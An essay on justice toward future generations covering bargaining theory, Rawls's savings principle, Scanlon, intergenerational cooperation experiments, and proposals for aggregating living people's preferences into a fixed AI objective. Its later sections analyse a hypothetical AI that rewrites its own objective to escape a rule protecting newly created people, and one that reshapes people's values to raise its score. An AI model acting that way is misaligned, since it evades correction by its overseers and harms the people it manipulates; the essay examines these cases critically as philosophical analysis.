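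Weidinger and colleagues also asked people which principle they would choose if they played again in a different field, this time knowing which one. The most informative answers came from people whose first choice had helped them but would no longer do so. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stood by that principle, against 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent. The result for helping the worst-off matters for terms that nobody can enforce, because people who had chosen that principle without knowing their position were more willing to keep to it when doing so meant giving up a bonus. But the second round was hypothetical, so no real bonus was at stake.

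Fear of landing in a poor field doesn't seem to explain the choices well. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for about 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and mentions of fairness for about 51 per cent. But participants explained their choices only after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off will naturally mention fairness. The fourth study also raises doubt about fairness as the explanation, because people were still more likely to help the worst-off behind the veil when they knew the others were bots, to whom it is hard to be unfair.

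The result fits Rawls's prediction better than Harsanyi's, but both principles on offer were defined by numbers of trees, not utility. If a few extra trees matter more to someone who has hardly any, helping the poorest fields might also maximise total utility. Earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for mixed principles, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise, but Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer one.

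Each participant also chose alone and anonymously, without persuading or bargaining with anyone. The studies therefore test how a veil of ignorance changes one person's judgement, the part of the procedure Harsanyi and Rawls relied on. They can't show whether a group whose members know their own bargaining power would agree to go behind the veil.

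## Whether future people can be party to a bargain

Suppose the doctor is expecting a baby when the three adults bargain over the settlement's stores. The baby will be born whatever they agree. If they agree on nothing, it will grow up on the doctor's plot, so we can say roughly how well its life would go without a deal. The baby therefore has a disagreement point but can't use it, because it has nothing to trade, can't refuse to sign and can't threaten anyone's grain. People who will live in two hundred years are just as powerless, and the adults will never meet them.

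The Nash solution multiplies everyone's gains, uᵢ − dᵢ, where dᵢ is a person's disagreement point, or what they would get without a deal. A child who will exist only if the adults agree to raise children never exists if the talks fail, so the child has no disagreement point and the formula is undefined.

We could measure the child's gain relative to a life barely worth living, and leave the child out of the product for any option in which the child doesn't exist. Say the farmer and the doctor would each get 0 without a deal. Raising no children would give them 8 each, a product of 64. Raising one would give them 6 each and the child 1, a product of 36, so they raise none. But the unit of the child's utility is arbitrary. If we double the child's numbers, the same life counts as 2, the product is 72, and they raise the child. This method therefore loses the independence from units that made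 the Nash solution attractive.

Or we could give never existing a utility of 0. Having no children then gives the child a gain of zero, so the whole product is zero, and any deal that creates the child and benefits everyone even slightly scores higher. The child in effect has a veto over not being created. Other possible children have the same veto, and they can't all exist. In Parfit's example, Clare can conceive now or in two months, but not both. Whatever she does, one possible child gains nothing, so every option scores zero and the formula can't rank them. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, also doubt that comparing existence with never existing makes sense.

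### A chain of overlapping lives

David Gauthier thought a bargain could extend to distant generations because generations "do not march on and off the stage of life in a body". Everyone deals with both older and younger people. When people agree on terms with their elders, they must consider the terms they will need from those who come after them, who must do the same in turn.

*Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius 1999) gives an example in which a man can punish his aunt for spending money he will need, even if she dies before his birth. He will look after her daughter in the daughter's old age only if he has £10,000. The daughter knows this, so unless her mother sets the money aside for him, she will save for her own old age instead of caring for her mother. If buying care would cost the mother more than £10,000, she does better to save the money for her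 nephew.

The philosopher Joseph Heath turned Gauthier's idea into a repeated game in 1997. In Arrhenius's simplified version, people live for eighty years and a new generation arrives every twenty, so four people of different ages always farm a cornfield together. In each twenty-year period, everyone who cooperates gets 2x, where x is the number of cooperators, and everyone who doesn't gets 2x + 3, so each gets 3 if nobody cooperates.

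People in their last period of life never cooperate, because nobody can punish them afterwards. The other three do, because if one of them stopped, all cooperation would end from the next period on. In each period the oldest person gets 9 and the others get 6 each, so someone who cooperates until their last period gets 27 over a lifetime. Someone who refuses to cooperate when young gets 7 and then 3 in each later period, or 16 over a lifetime.

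Now suppose the first four people can use a fertiliser that gives them a bigger harvest but ruins the soil from the fifth period on. From then on, nobody can gain by cooperating. People in the fourth period therefore have no future cooperation to lose, so they stop cooperating. People in the third period foresee this and stop too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period, where everyone gets 3. This gives the first four a selfish reason not to use the fertiliser. Heath concluded that each generation has an effective threat against all earlier ones, and that only policies fair to all future generations can last.

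### A loss that arrives late

The threat disappears if the soil recovers. Arrhenius supposes that the fertiliser ruins only the fifth period's harvest. In the fourth period, the two oldest people stop cooperating because neither will live to share another good harvest. The two youngest will live to share one, so they continue, even though they get only 4 each. The youngest would get at most 14 over a lifetime by stopping, instead of 22. Cooperation therefore survives, and nothing deters the first four from using the fertiliser.

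Adding up Arrhenius's payoffs from the first period onwards gives these totals for each person.

| Person | Without the fertiliser | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest in the first period | 9 | 12 |
| Second oldest | 15 | 18 |
| Third oldest | 21 | 24 |
| Youngest in the first period | 27 | 28 |
| Born in the second period | 27 | 22 |
| Born in the third period | 27 | 22 |
| Born in the fourth period | 27 | 22 |
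| Born in the fifth period | 27 | 24 |
| Born later | 27 | 27 |

All four people who make the decision gain, including the youngest, who is still alive when cooperation weakens. The four who live through the ruined harvest lose a total of 18, while the first four gain only 10. People in the sixth period could then use the fertiliser again.

With four generations alive at once, the chain fails to prevent harms that last up to two periods. In Heath's own version, eight generations are alive at once and the limit is six periods. The limit therefore depends on how finely we divide people into generations, and Arrhenius sees no obvious non-arbitrary way to do this.

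Bargaining also fails to rule out some permanent harms. If the fertiliser leaves cooperation only slightly better than working alone, later people will still cooperate. The first generation could also damage the rivers and forests that people would depend on if cooperation failed. Arrhenius imagines a policy by which the first generation lowers later people's disagreement point, their payoff without cooperation, from 3 to 0 and leaves them a gain from cooperation of only 1. Later people would then have to cooperate to survive.

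Gauthier's proviso may not forbid a policy that damages land, because the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that the policy makes the people who inherit that land worse off.

### Attempts to repair the chain

Heath knew that his game allowed both good and bad outcomes. To choose among them, he proposed an imaginary bargain between generations that would share the gains from cooperation roughly equally. Because game theory doesn't determine which outcome people will settle on, he thought "the theorist is free, quite literally, to make something up". Arrhenius replies that later people would lose by refusing to cooperate, so earlier people have no reason to fear a refusal. If an imaginary fair bargain determines the terms, self-interest no longer explains why anyone should keep to them.

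Arrhenius also distrusts Heath's method of reasoning backwards from the last period. The method makes extreme assumptions about how rational people are and what they believe about one another's rationality. It also seems to prove that a professor can't give a surprise examination next week, although students know that professors can. If the method fails in Heath's case too, he loses his argument even against the fertiliser that permanently ruins the soil.

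Heath still thinks overlapping generations cooperate. His example in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* (2025) is retirement. Many people in developed countries give up about 20 per cent of their earnings while working and then live for about 18 years without working. Their savings can't feed them unless younger people produce the food, and younger people could refuse to support them, for instance by letting inflation destroy the savings. Younger people keep supporting them partly because they expect the same treatment later. Retirement shows that a chain of cooperation between generations can support very large transfers. But retired people only need the young to remain productive for the next few decades, and a harm that arrives in a century doesn't affect that.

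Fausto Corvino argues that future people already benefit the living, because the living can reasonably expect them to be economically active. Living adults might build a mill now because they expect their great-grandchildren to use and maintain it. Wiseman (2025), in *On synchronic direct intergenerational reciprocity*, replies that reciprocity-based theories of justice require a different relation. One difference is that the great-grandchildren can't withdraw this expectation to protest the terms.

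*Zipper arguments and duties regarding future generations* (Meijers, 2024) discusses an approach that doesn't make future people parties, which argues that we have duties *regarding* them whether or not we have duties *to* them. For example, the mother might owe it to her daughter to save for the nephew. Meijers thinks these arguments face several serious problems. The nephew gets only what the daughter's concern for him requires, even if he needs much more.

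Arrhenius concludes that a contract between people who don't care about one another may suit informed, competent adults, but finds it "somewhat bizarre" to apply it to children and the unborn. His examples justify at least the narrower conclusion that self-interest protects future people only when harming them would disrupt cooperation among people alive now.

### Rawls's savings principle

Nobody can use their bargaining power behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, so the weakness of future people shouldn't matter there. But Rawls still had to decide who is behind the veil. Stephen Gardiner's *A Contract on Future Generations?* points out that Rawls, like Gauthier, relied on a chain connecting the generations.

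In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the people behind the veil know that they all belong to one generation, but not which one. Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, argues that they must also know that theirs will be the first generation to follow whatever principle they choose. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and they can't change that, so if they care only about themselves, they will save nothing.

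Rawls therefore assumed that the parties are heads of families who care about the next one or two generations, who in turn care about the ones after them. Under these conditions, he thought, people would agree to save until they had secured just institutions. After that, no generation would have to leave more than it had inherited. Rawls didn't want poor early generations to make sacrifices just so that later ones could be rich.

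Finneron-Burns objects that the concern for descendants is arbitrary. Elsewhere Rawls assumes that people behind the veil take no interest in one another, because he doesn't want justice to depend on generosity. If he can add concern for grandchildren to get a savings principle, someone else can add concern for contemporaries to get complete equality. The veil also becomes unnecessary, since people who know that they have descendants they care about, and that their generation goes first, would choose the same principle without it.

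This chain also fails to prevent delayed harms. Brian Barry called policies with such effects "sleepers". Suppose the settlement buries poisonous waste in drums that will leak in 150 years. The adults care about their children and grandchildren, who will be safe. The waste will already be in the ground by the time anyone cares about the people who will drink the water.

A defender could say that caring about your children includes caring about what they care about. This does pass concern from one generation to the next, but the concern may weaken at each step. Suppose each generation gives the next one's utility half as much weight as its own comfort, and that utility includes the next generation's concern for its successors. The first generation then gives the fifth generation's comfort (1/2)⁴, or one sixteenth, as much weight as its own.

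Rawls later adopted a different rule, which Jane English had suggested in 1977. People behind the veil choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. This rule doesn't require them to care about their descendants. If they choose to save nothing, they must suppose their ancestors left them nothing. If they choose to save almost everything, they inherit a great deal but have to pass nearly all of it on, so they will choose something in between. The rule also deals with the buried waste, because nobody would want to inherit drums that leak in their lifetime.

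But Gustafsson and Mogensen point out that it isn't clear what people "would want" their ancestors to have done. If you are glad to be alive, perhaps you want them to have saved exactly as much as they did, since otherwise you wouldn't exist. By that standard, any amount they saved would be just.

Gustafsson and Mogensen raise another problem, which the three adults in the settlement illustrate. These adults are the first generation. They can save nothing and have no children, or they can live frugally and raise children who will be much better off. Suppose they choose a principle from behind the veil, which is supposed to hide which generation they belong to. Nobody can choose never to have existed, and the second generation will exist only if the principle requires saving. Everyone behind the veil can therefore work out that they belong to the first generation, so they choose to save nothing.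 They also satisfy English's rule, since they have no ancestors.

### A contract among all generations

The principle chosen behind the veil affects who will ever live, so it would be circular to have everyone who will ever live choose it, even if that might seem fairer. We could include people who might never exist, but then most of those choosing the principle would never live under it, and Barry doubted that this made sense. Tim Mulgan suggested that cautious people might even choose that nobody should exist, to avoid the risk of a terrible life.

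Gustafsson and Mogensen propose that people behind the veil should treat their choice as evidence of the principle that all generations follow, not as a cause of anything. Choosing to save is then good news because it indicates that earlier generations saved too. Since their choice doesn't cause a second generation to exist, they can't use it to work out that they belong to the first. All the people who ever live can therefore take part without contradiction.

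They still need to decide how likely they are to be in each generation. In one of Gustafsson and Mogensen's examples, if the first generation doesn't save, it gets 5 and leaves no successors. If it saves, it gets 1, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a second generation of the same size that gets 13.

- If people think they are equally likely to be in either generation, saving gives an expected (1 + 13)/2 = 7, so they save.
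- If they think they are equally likely to be in the first generation with successors, the second generation, or the first generation without successors, saving gives (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5, so they are indifferent.
- If they first consider whether the second generation exists, and then divide their chances equally among the generations that do, saving gives half of 7 plus half of 1, which is 4, so they don't save.

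The first two methods can lead people, over a series of choices, to a plan that is worse for everyone than another plan would be, however chance turns out. Gustafsson and Mogensen therefore prefer the third, which amounts to maximising expected average well-being. Their contract between generations ends with a formula much like Harsanyi's, with the probability of being a given person serving as a weight.

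### Justifying a policy to whoever exists

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases morality on what people can justify to one another. On his view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People deserve a justification because they can assess reasons, not because they have something to offer. A homeless man with severe disabilities may be unable to help or harm you, but you still owe him a justification. Scanlon explicitly includes people who are not yet born, and Finneron-Burns develops his view into an account of what we owe them.

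We don't need to know who future people will be to consider their reasons. We can ask what reasons anyone living near buried waste in 150 years would have to reject a principle that allowed the burial. Finneron-Burns compares Carol, who lives now and would have to spend money on a hybrid car, with Fred, who will live in the future. If Carol and others may drive whatever they like, Fred's health, income and food supply will suffer. Carol has a reason to reject a rule requiring her to buy a hybrid, but Fred has a stronger reason to reject letting people drive whatever they like. Present people could still justify using up resources they need to live decently, depending on how much later people would suffer.

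Part of Finneron-Burns's answer to the non-identity problem is to exclude any reason that depends on whether a principle causes a particular person to exist. The people who drink the polluted water can object to it, and nobody can reply that, without the waste, other people would be living there instead. This gives later people a claim they couldn't get by bargaining. But the exclusion needs a strong defence, because someone with a good life might reasonably think their existence counts in favour of the policy that led to it. Excluding these reasons also doesn't settle by itself how many children the settlement should raise, since a child who is never conceived can't object.

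Scanlon's method also isn't bargaining, because Fred can't hold out for better terms. Somebody has to judge that his burden is heavier than Carol's, which requires the kind of interpersonal comparison that the Nash solution avoids.

### Trustees at the table

Someone who wants an actual bargain could appoint trustees to negotiate for future people. Suppose the three adults and some trustees have to divide 90 sacks of grain. Each adult wants as many sacks as possible, and all the trustees want as many as possible to go into a store for later generations. Everyone must agree. If there are m trustees, the Nash solution maximises

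a × b × c × sᵐ

where a, b and c are the adults' gains over what they would get if the talks failed, and s is the store's gain. The store's gain appears m times because each trustee counts it as their own. The table shows how many sacks go into the store.

| Trustees | Failure: nobody gets any grain | Failure: half goes into the store and the adults get none | Failure: the adults take it all |
|---|---|---|---|
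| 1 | 22.5 | 56.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 67.5 | 0 |
| 27 | 81 | 85.5 | 0 |

Maximising the product is the same as maximising its logarithm, log a + log b + log c + m log s. The number of trustees, m, is therefore the weight on the store's gain, so whoever decides how many to appoint also decides, before the talks begin, how much the future counts. The rule for failed talks can matter even more. In the last column, the trustees would get nothing however many there were, because the adults already have all the grain and would lose by giving any up.

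The number of future people may depend on the bargain, which is a problem for the seemingly fair proposal to give each of them one trustee. If the adults are negotiating over how many children to raise, they would have to know the result before they could decide how many trustees to invite.

The trustees' goal is also unclear. Gustafsson and Mogensen argue that if a trustee can represent only someone who exists, and can't affect who that is, the trustees can work out that they represent the first generation, just as the people behind the veil could. If a trustee can represent someone who may never exist, the trustee has to compare existing with not existing. Finneron-Burns considers trustees who represent whoever comes to exist. But trustees won't live under the terms, so they may accept risks for others that they wouldn't take themselves. If we require them to accept only burdens they would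 bear themselves, they come close to the impartial observer whom Rawls rejected.

So a bargain with trustees seems to depend on an earlier decision about weights. A contractualist can reply that every method, including adding up utilities, needs a list of the people who count. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) note in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations* that theories like Rawls's must specify who receives benefits, who is responsible for providing them, and what counts as a belief that "we all" share. But giving someone standing doesn't determine how much their gain is worth compared with another person's, and giving everyone one vote doesn't require measuring anyone's utility.

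Scanlon's version allows a better reply, because it has no seats to allocate and no talks that could fail. Only individual complaints count, so a complaint about the water is no stronger when 27 people share it than when one person has it, and nobody has to decide how many trustees to appoint. But refusing to let numbers count is also a decision about how to weigh people's interests, and someone who thinks poisoning 27 people is worse than poisoning one will want a reason for that decision.

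None of this helps the trustees in an actual negotiation, because their veto comes from living adults, who can take it away. If the adults grant it only because they care about their descendants, their utilities already include that care, and the trustees can't secure much more than the adults wanted to give. If the adults grant it because future people should have a say regardless of what the adults prefer, they have made an impartial decision before the bargaining starts.

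## Counting only the people alive now

Alex Mennen thought that people who are not yet born did not need to be represented, either directly or by a trustee. In his 2014 essay about Alice, Bob and Charlie, he proposed that the designers of a very powerful AI combine the preferences of everyone alive when they build it. The AI would keep that combination as its objective permanently, even as new people are born and people's preferences change. He tentatively called this *current-population utilitarianism*. By "current" he meant the whole period in which people can still affect whether anyone builds such an AI and what it will do, rather than an exact date.

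Mennen wrote that if it were up to him, the AI would maximise his own utility function, which he described as at least somewhat altruistic. But he couldn't build an AI alone, and few people would help him build that one. He therefore had to offer something to everyone who could help or hinder the project, which only people alive around the time of building can do. He saw no reason to make sacrifices for people born later unless someone living cares about them, in which case that person's utility function already includes that care.

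Vanessa Kosoy also limited her bargain to everyone alive. Like Mennen, she argued that only living people have to be won over before the launch. Her other, technical reason was that an AI can find and study people who exist but has no reliable way to pick out particular people who don't.

Mennen uses a bargainer's reason to decide whose preferences count, and then aggregates them. It is hard to see why power should affect only who is counted, and not the weight each person gets. An engineer who could delay the project by a year could demand more weight than a farmer who couldn't delay it at all, and Mennen doesn't say why the engineer should accept less. He also counts people who have no power, such as the doctor's baby if it is born the week before the launch.

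### Adding people as they are born

The AI could instead keep revising the list to serve whoever is alive at the time. Democracies do something similar, since their electorates change every year. Mennen rejected this because it isn't time-consistent. In his example, everyone alive is a sadist who wants to torture only people who don't want to be tortured, and the sadists would like the AI to create such people.

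An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose there are ten sadists, and the AI could create two people. Each sadist would get a utility of 1 if the two were tortured and −0.1 if they were left in peace, because somebody has to feed them. Each new person would get −20 from a life of torture and 0 from a life without it.

| Plan | Total for the ten sadists | Total for all twelve people |
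|---|---|---|
| Create nobody | 0 | No longer possible |
| Create two people and torture them | 10 | −30 |
| Create two people and leave them in peace | −1 | −1 |

At first only the sadists count, so the AI judges it best to create two people and torture them. Once it has created them, twelve people count. Torture now scores −30 and peace scores −1, so the AI leaves the new people alone. It ends up with the plan it ranked last at the start, even though it has learned nothing unexpected.

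An AI that can foresee this has two ways to avoid it. It can create nobody, which scores 0, or it can rewrite its objective before the births so that the new people will never count, and then carry out the torture for a score of 10. Under its current objective, the second option is better, so a powerful AI that starts with the updating rule has a reason to abolish the rule while the old list is still in force. The adults who wanted ten children to drain the marsh would have given their AI the same reason, even though their preferences weren't vicious.

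As an argument against updating, this works. But it is an odd advertisement for Mennen's alternative, because an AI with a fixed list of sadists would create the two people and torture them. The updating rule at least spares them, provided nobody repeals it in time. Consistency is also cheap. An AI that never tortures anyone, whatever people prefer, is just as consistent, and so is one that counts everybody who will ever live. (Mennen rejected that last option for another reason, which is that the AI might replace humans with beings who are easier to please.)

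A defender can answer that most real people aren't sadists, and that nearly everyone alive would strongly object to creating victims. This is probably true, but it means that the protection of anyone the AI creates depends entirely on what people want when the AI is launched.

### "If you want it, it already counts"

Mennen anticipated the complaint that his AI would discriminate against people created after the launch. He replied that, to the extent you don't want it to, your utility function includes that wish. He gave essentially the same reply to people who worried that cultural values would stagnate and to people who expected their own preferences to change.

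The strength of this reply depends on how much people alive now care about future people. Suppose each of the three adults in the settlement values a future child's good at one fifth of their own, leaving aside the adults' concern for one another. Each child then has a weight of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If each adult loses 1 under a plan and each of four future children gains 1, the AI rejects the plan because the weighted gain of 2.4 is less than the loss of 3. If the children had rows of their own, the gain would be 6.4 and the AI would accept the plan.

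The reply looks much better in a larger population. Suppose eight billion people each value any stranger's good at only a billionth of their own. Someone born after the launch then has a weight of 8, all from other people's concern, while someone already alive has a weight of 9, because their concern for themselves adds 1. Very faint goodwill would therefore give future people eight ninths of the weight of the living. This requires the goodwill to be spread evenly and to keep growing in step with the number of people who need it, and neither condition is likely to hold exactly.

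Concern for people's welfare also differs from respect for their preferences. If the farmer wants every great-grandchild to work the land, the AI would count that wish as care for them, even if they would all rather do something else.

On stagnation, Mennen pointed out in the discussion below his essay that a fixed objective can respond to changing values. Let x be the amount of marsh that the AI drains, and let c be positive when people prefer farmland and negative when they prefer wetland. If the objective is

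U = c × x

then the AI drains as much as possible while c is positive and as little as possible once c turns negative. The formula never changes, but the recommended action does. Mennen admitted that so simple a model behaves strangely, because the AI could also raise its score by changing c until people liked whatever was there.

So values can change under a fixed objective, but only as far as the people it counts wanted to let them. Someone who is sure they are right doesn't want their values to drift, and the AI will give that certainty full weight forever. New generations are one of the ways that values change.

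A critic of Kosoy's version worried about what would happen if the living disagreed on whether to share power. Suppose 90 per cent want future people to join the bargain once they exist, and 10 per cent agree only if they keep their own share. If the bargain is repeated, the group willing to share keeps losing power. For example, suppose sharers give half of their power to newcomers in each round, and one newcomer in ten refuses to share further. Sharers as a group then lose 5 per cent of their power each round, and after twelve rounds they hold less than half of all power. Kosoy replied that the first bargain would settle everything and would not be repeated, so the 10 per cent would permanently keep roughly 10 per cent of the power. She thought this was acceptable in exchange for their support.

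People seem willing to bind their successors. Halali and Perez (2025), in *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, tested a mechanism that lets one generation commit later ones to keep cooperating, and found widespread support for it despite its costs. Such a commitment can protect a distant generation from a selfish one in between. This protection is the best argument for a fixed objective, and a changing electorate can't offer it. But a commitment to keep conserving a shared resource is easier to trust than a commitment to everything people happened to want in the year of the launch.

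### Choosing the voters

Mennen's argument also implies that the designers could leave out many poor people alive now, since they can't help or hinder an AI project either. He answered that a project needs public support, and that a plan to serve only rich people in rich countries wouldn't get it.

One reader doubted that this was enough. Rich people often assume that everyone shares their preferences, so they might be satisfied with a list that leaves out the poor. And if the public whose support the project needs also cares about future people, it may insist on including them. Nobody could know without surveys. Mennen agreed about the surveys but said he would argue against including future people rather than give in. He thought each person would lose fairly little by counting the roughly seven billion others then alive, because their preferences are human and not too different. Future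 people could be far more numerous and want radically different things, so counting them might be catastrophic by the standards of the living. As a compromise, the reader suggested discounting future people steeply enough that children and grandchildren matter but strange, distant descendants hardly do.

On this account, poor people are included only because the public would object if they weren't. A government that built its AI in secret wouldn't have that reason to include them. Poor people are in the same position as the builder who is too ill to work.

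*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) explains that a vote can't settle who counts, because somebody has to choose the voters first. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Designers can't leave the question to the AI either, because the AI would have to start by consulting somebody.

Suppose twenty children will be born in the settlement over the next thirty years, whatever anyone decides. The three adults vote two to one against counting the children's preferences. If the children could vote too, and all voted to be counted, the result would be 21 to 2 in favour. Each electorate would vote for its own membership, so another vote couldn't show which electorate was the right one to ask.

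This does less damage to Mennen, who claimed only that the necessary people would accept his list, than to someone who defends the current-population rule as democratic. The usual argument for democracy is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and the AI's decisions will affect people born after the launch more than anyone. Baum adds that designers who give up on social choice and program the AI to promote welfare instead still have to decide whether the welfare of future generations counts.

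Baum also considers children, who can't vote. About a quarter of people are under 15. He thinks that leaving them out may do little harm as long as their parents have standing, because parents invest so much in their children. This is Mennen's reply, and it is convincing for children. Baum doesn't expect it to work as well for later generations, because psychologists typically find that people value future events and future generations less than the present. He draws an analogy with a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to go. One study found that energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how the car was programmed. Driving faster shortens the passengers' journey, but the pollution affects everyone else, including people who haven't been born.

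### How people treat those who come after them

Whether the living can stand in for later people is partly an empirical question. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested it with an experiment called the Intergenerational Goods Game. Five people form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, from which each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next generation. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation, the game has an 80 per cent chance of continuing.

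The players were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. They received 50 cents for taking part and could earn up to a dollar more in the game. Since later groups can't reward or punish earlier ones, a selfish player should always take 20.

When each person decided separately, 68 per cent took a fair share of 10 units or fewer, but the pools still collapsed. Only 4 of the 18 games that reached a second generation still had a full pool, and no fourth generation received one. In another 20 games, each person proposed an amount and everyone in the group received the median proposal. All 20 pools lasted until the game ended.

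Arithmetic explains much of the difference. If 68 per cent of people are willing to take a fair share, the chance that all five members of a group are willing is only about 15 per cent, and one or two greedy players can be enough to ruin the pool. The chance that at least three are willing, which is all that a median vote requires, is about 81 per cent. When people voted, the proportion who chose 10 or fewer also rose to 88 per cent, which raises that chance to about 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some people will make a sacrifice only if they know that others can't take advantage of it.

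With voting, lowering the amount that a group could safely take by 10 units reduced the chance of saving the pool by about 15 percentage points. Voting also failed when it didn't bind everyone. When three people voted and the other two took what they liked, 1.5 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations in simulations based on the players' decisions, compared with 84 per cent when all five voted.

Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) separated selfishness towards later people from distrust of contemporaries in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*. They used a pool of 60 units that refilled if a generation took no more than 30. With one person in each generation, 97.8 per cent of 137 participants left enough in the first generation for the pool to refill. With three people deciding at the same time without talking, only 69.9 per cent of 123 participants kept to their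 fair share. Each participant chose for the first, middle and last generations before a random draw gave them a position. A selfish person would still have taken everything in each position, but considering all three may have kept the later players in mind.

These results support Mennen's position more than the collapsed pools might suggest. Like a binding vote, an AI that acts on one objective for everybody removes people's fear of being the only one to make a sacrifice. It would act on what people want for later generations, which seems more generous than what they do when they distrust each other. If several rival AIs divided the world, the better comparison would be the vote that bound only three of the five people.

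But adding utilities can give a different result from a median vote. Suppose three people in a group of five value saving the pool for the next group at 12 units. For each of them, taking 10 units and saving the pool is worth 22, while taking 20 and emptying it is worth 20. The other two care only about their own units. Saving the pool wins the vote by three to two, but its total utility is 3 × 22 + 2 × 10 = 86, while emptying it gives 100. An AI that adds utilities on this scale therefore empties the pool. Range normalisation would reverse the result, because with only two options it scores each person's favourite 1 and the other 0, so the totals match the vote. Mennen mentioned that some normalisation is necessary but didn't choose one, and in this example the choice determines whether the next group gets anything.

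The living also don't care equally about everyone who will come after them. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes two preregistered studies, one with 1,393 participants in artificial groups and one with 1,781 that used Japanese and Chinese nationality. People were more likely to make the sustainable choice when it would benefit future members of their own group, and more selfish when it would benefit the other group. An AI with a fixed list of living people would inherit these attitudes. A small nation's descendants would have few living people to favour them, and a new kind of person might have none.

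Self-interest can help a little. In *Having a stake in the future*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50 per cent chance of passing the resource on to themselves in the next generation. These players cooperated more, except when the researchers also played them the sound of people chatting. If the living expect the AI to keep them alive for centuries, they have a similar stake in the future, though they would share that future with people who have no say in it.

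### Giving someone the part of a future person

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested whether someone who speaks for later people can make a difference without the power to veto a deal. They put Japanese students in groups of three, each representing a generation, and gave each group ten minutes to choose between two options. The first group could share 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Whenever a group took the larger sum, both options fell by 900 yen for the next group. Over five generations, always taking the larger sum would yield 9,000 yen in total, compared with 13,500 yen for always taking the smaller.

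In seven of the twelve chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow, though that person's pay still came out of the present group's money. In those chains, 21 of 35 groups (60 per cent) chose the sustainable option, compared with 7 of 25 (28 per cent) in the other five.

The stand-ins seem to have changed other people's minds. About 54 per cent of the ordinary members of their groups ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of people in groups without a stand-in. The effect was clearest in groups where at least one member scored as less concerned for others on a standard questionnaire. Of these groups, 13 of the 21 with a stand-in chose the sustainable option, and none of the 9 without one did. But 10 of the 33 stand-ins whose final opinion the researchers could identify favoured taking the larger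 sum, against the interests of the people they were supposed to speak for.

The difference between 60 and 28 per cent is less certain than it looks. Each group could see on a whiteboard what the earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions weren't independent, but the main statistical test treated them as if they were. Among the first groups in each chain, which had nobody to copy, 5 of 7 chose sustainably with a stand-in and 1 of 5 without. That difference points the same way, but there were too few groups to establish much. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students whose professors give them a role may be unusually eager to play it, and that the participants could see the next groups sitting in the waiting room.

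Later studies mostly found smaller effects in the same direction. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, had individuals imagine being the next generation and make a request of the present one, then choose from their own position. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The impact of imaginary future generations* that this made people 15.8 per cent more likely to choose sustainably. Kuo and colleagues also ran their own survey in Taiwan in 2021 and kept 950 of 1,100 responses. They asked a random half of participants to imagine the lives of future people and speak as one of them. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over the existing policy by 11 per cent, but nobody had to pay the tax.

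Kuo and colleagues also review some failures. Shahrier and colleagues found that stand-ins in Bangladesh had a significant effect in rural areas but little effect in cities. Shaw and colleagues found that imagining future generations didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

Games like these are good for comparing procedures, because researchers can give similar people different rules and see what changes. One solid result is that a binding vote saves pools that individual choice destroys. The games are much weaker evidence of how much the living would give up for later people, because each player had a dollar or a few hundred yen at stake, and the "future generations" were other students or online workers who would be paid the same week. Hauser and colleagues note that real future people will include our relatives, will probably be richer than we are, and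 may have technology that repairs some of the damage.

Mennen's proposal also depends on attitudes that the games didn't test. All the players, earlier and later, wanted money, so nobody had to decide what to leave to people whose values they found repellent. The players also couldn't choose how many people would come after them or what those people would be like. A person might leave ten units for the next group and still give no weight to the wishes of a vast population with an alien culture, which is the case that worried Mennen.

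A language model could play the stand-in more cheaply than a student and would have no share of the money to protect, but research on models that stand in for living citizens gives reason for caution. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), researchers built artificial participants from data on real participants in a public deliberation. The artificial participants' opinions didn't shift as the real participants' had, and much of their movement could happen without any discussion between them. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that models assigned different personas held discussions that looked proper but lacked the differences of perspective that make human deliberation worthwhile.

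In both cases the researchers could compare the models with human deliberation. Nobody can do that for the people of 2150, so nobody could tell whether a model represented them accurately. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* suggests a more modest use, in which models raise arguments for people to consider. That could help a group notice a burden it was about to pass on to future people. Under Mennen's rule, though, the group would have to consider these arguments before the launch, because no argument on behalf of future people could change the objective afterwards.

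## Counting every generation in a known series

Suppose the settlement's designers reject Mennen's list and give a row to everyone who will ever live there. Assume too that the AI's choices don't affect who is born, so it knows which rows to fill in. It still has to do more than add rows, because people differ in how much they care about later years, and the list of rows may be infinite.

### Two people with different patience

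A *discount factor* is the number by which a person multiplies the value of a benefit for each year they must wait for it. Suppose the farmer's factor is 0.90 and the doctor's is 0.98. If a benefit worth 100 today comes in fifty years, it is worth about 0.5 to the farmer and about 36 to the doctor. Each applies a single factor to every year, which economists call exponential discounting, so each makes time-consistent plans.

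If the AI gives the two people equal weight, a benefit t years away keeps this fraction of its value:

(0.90ᵗ + 0.98ᵗ) / 2

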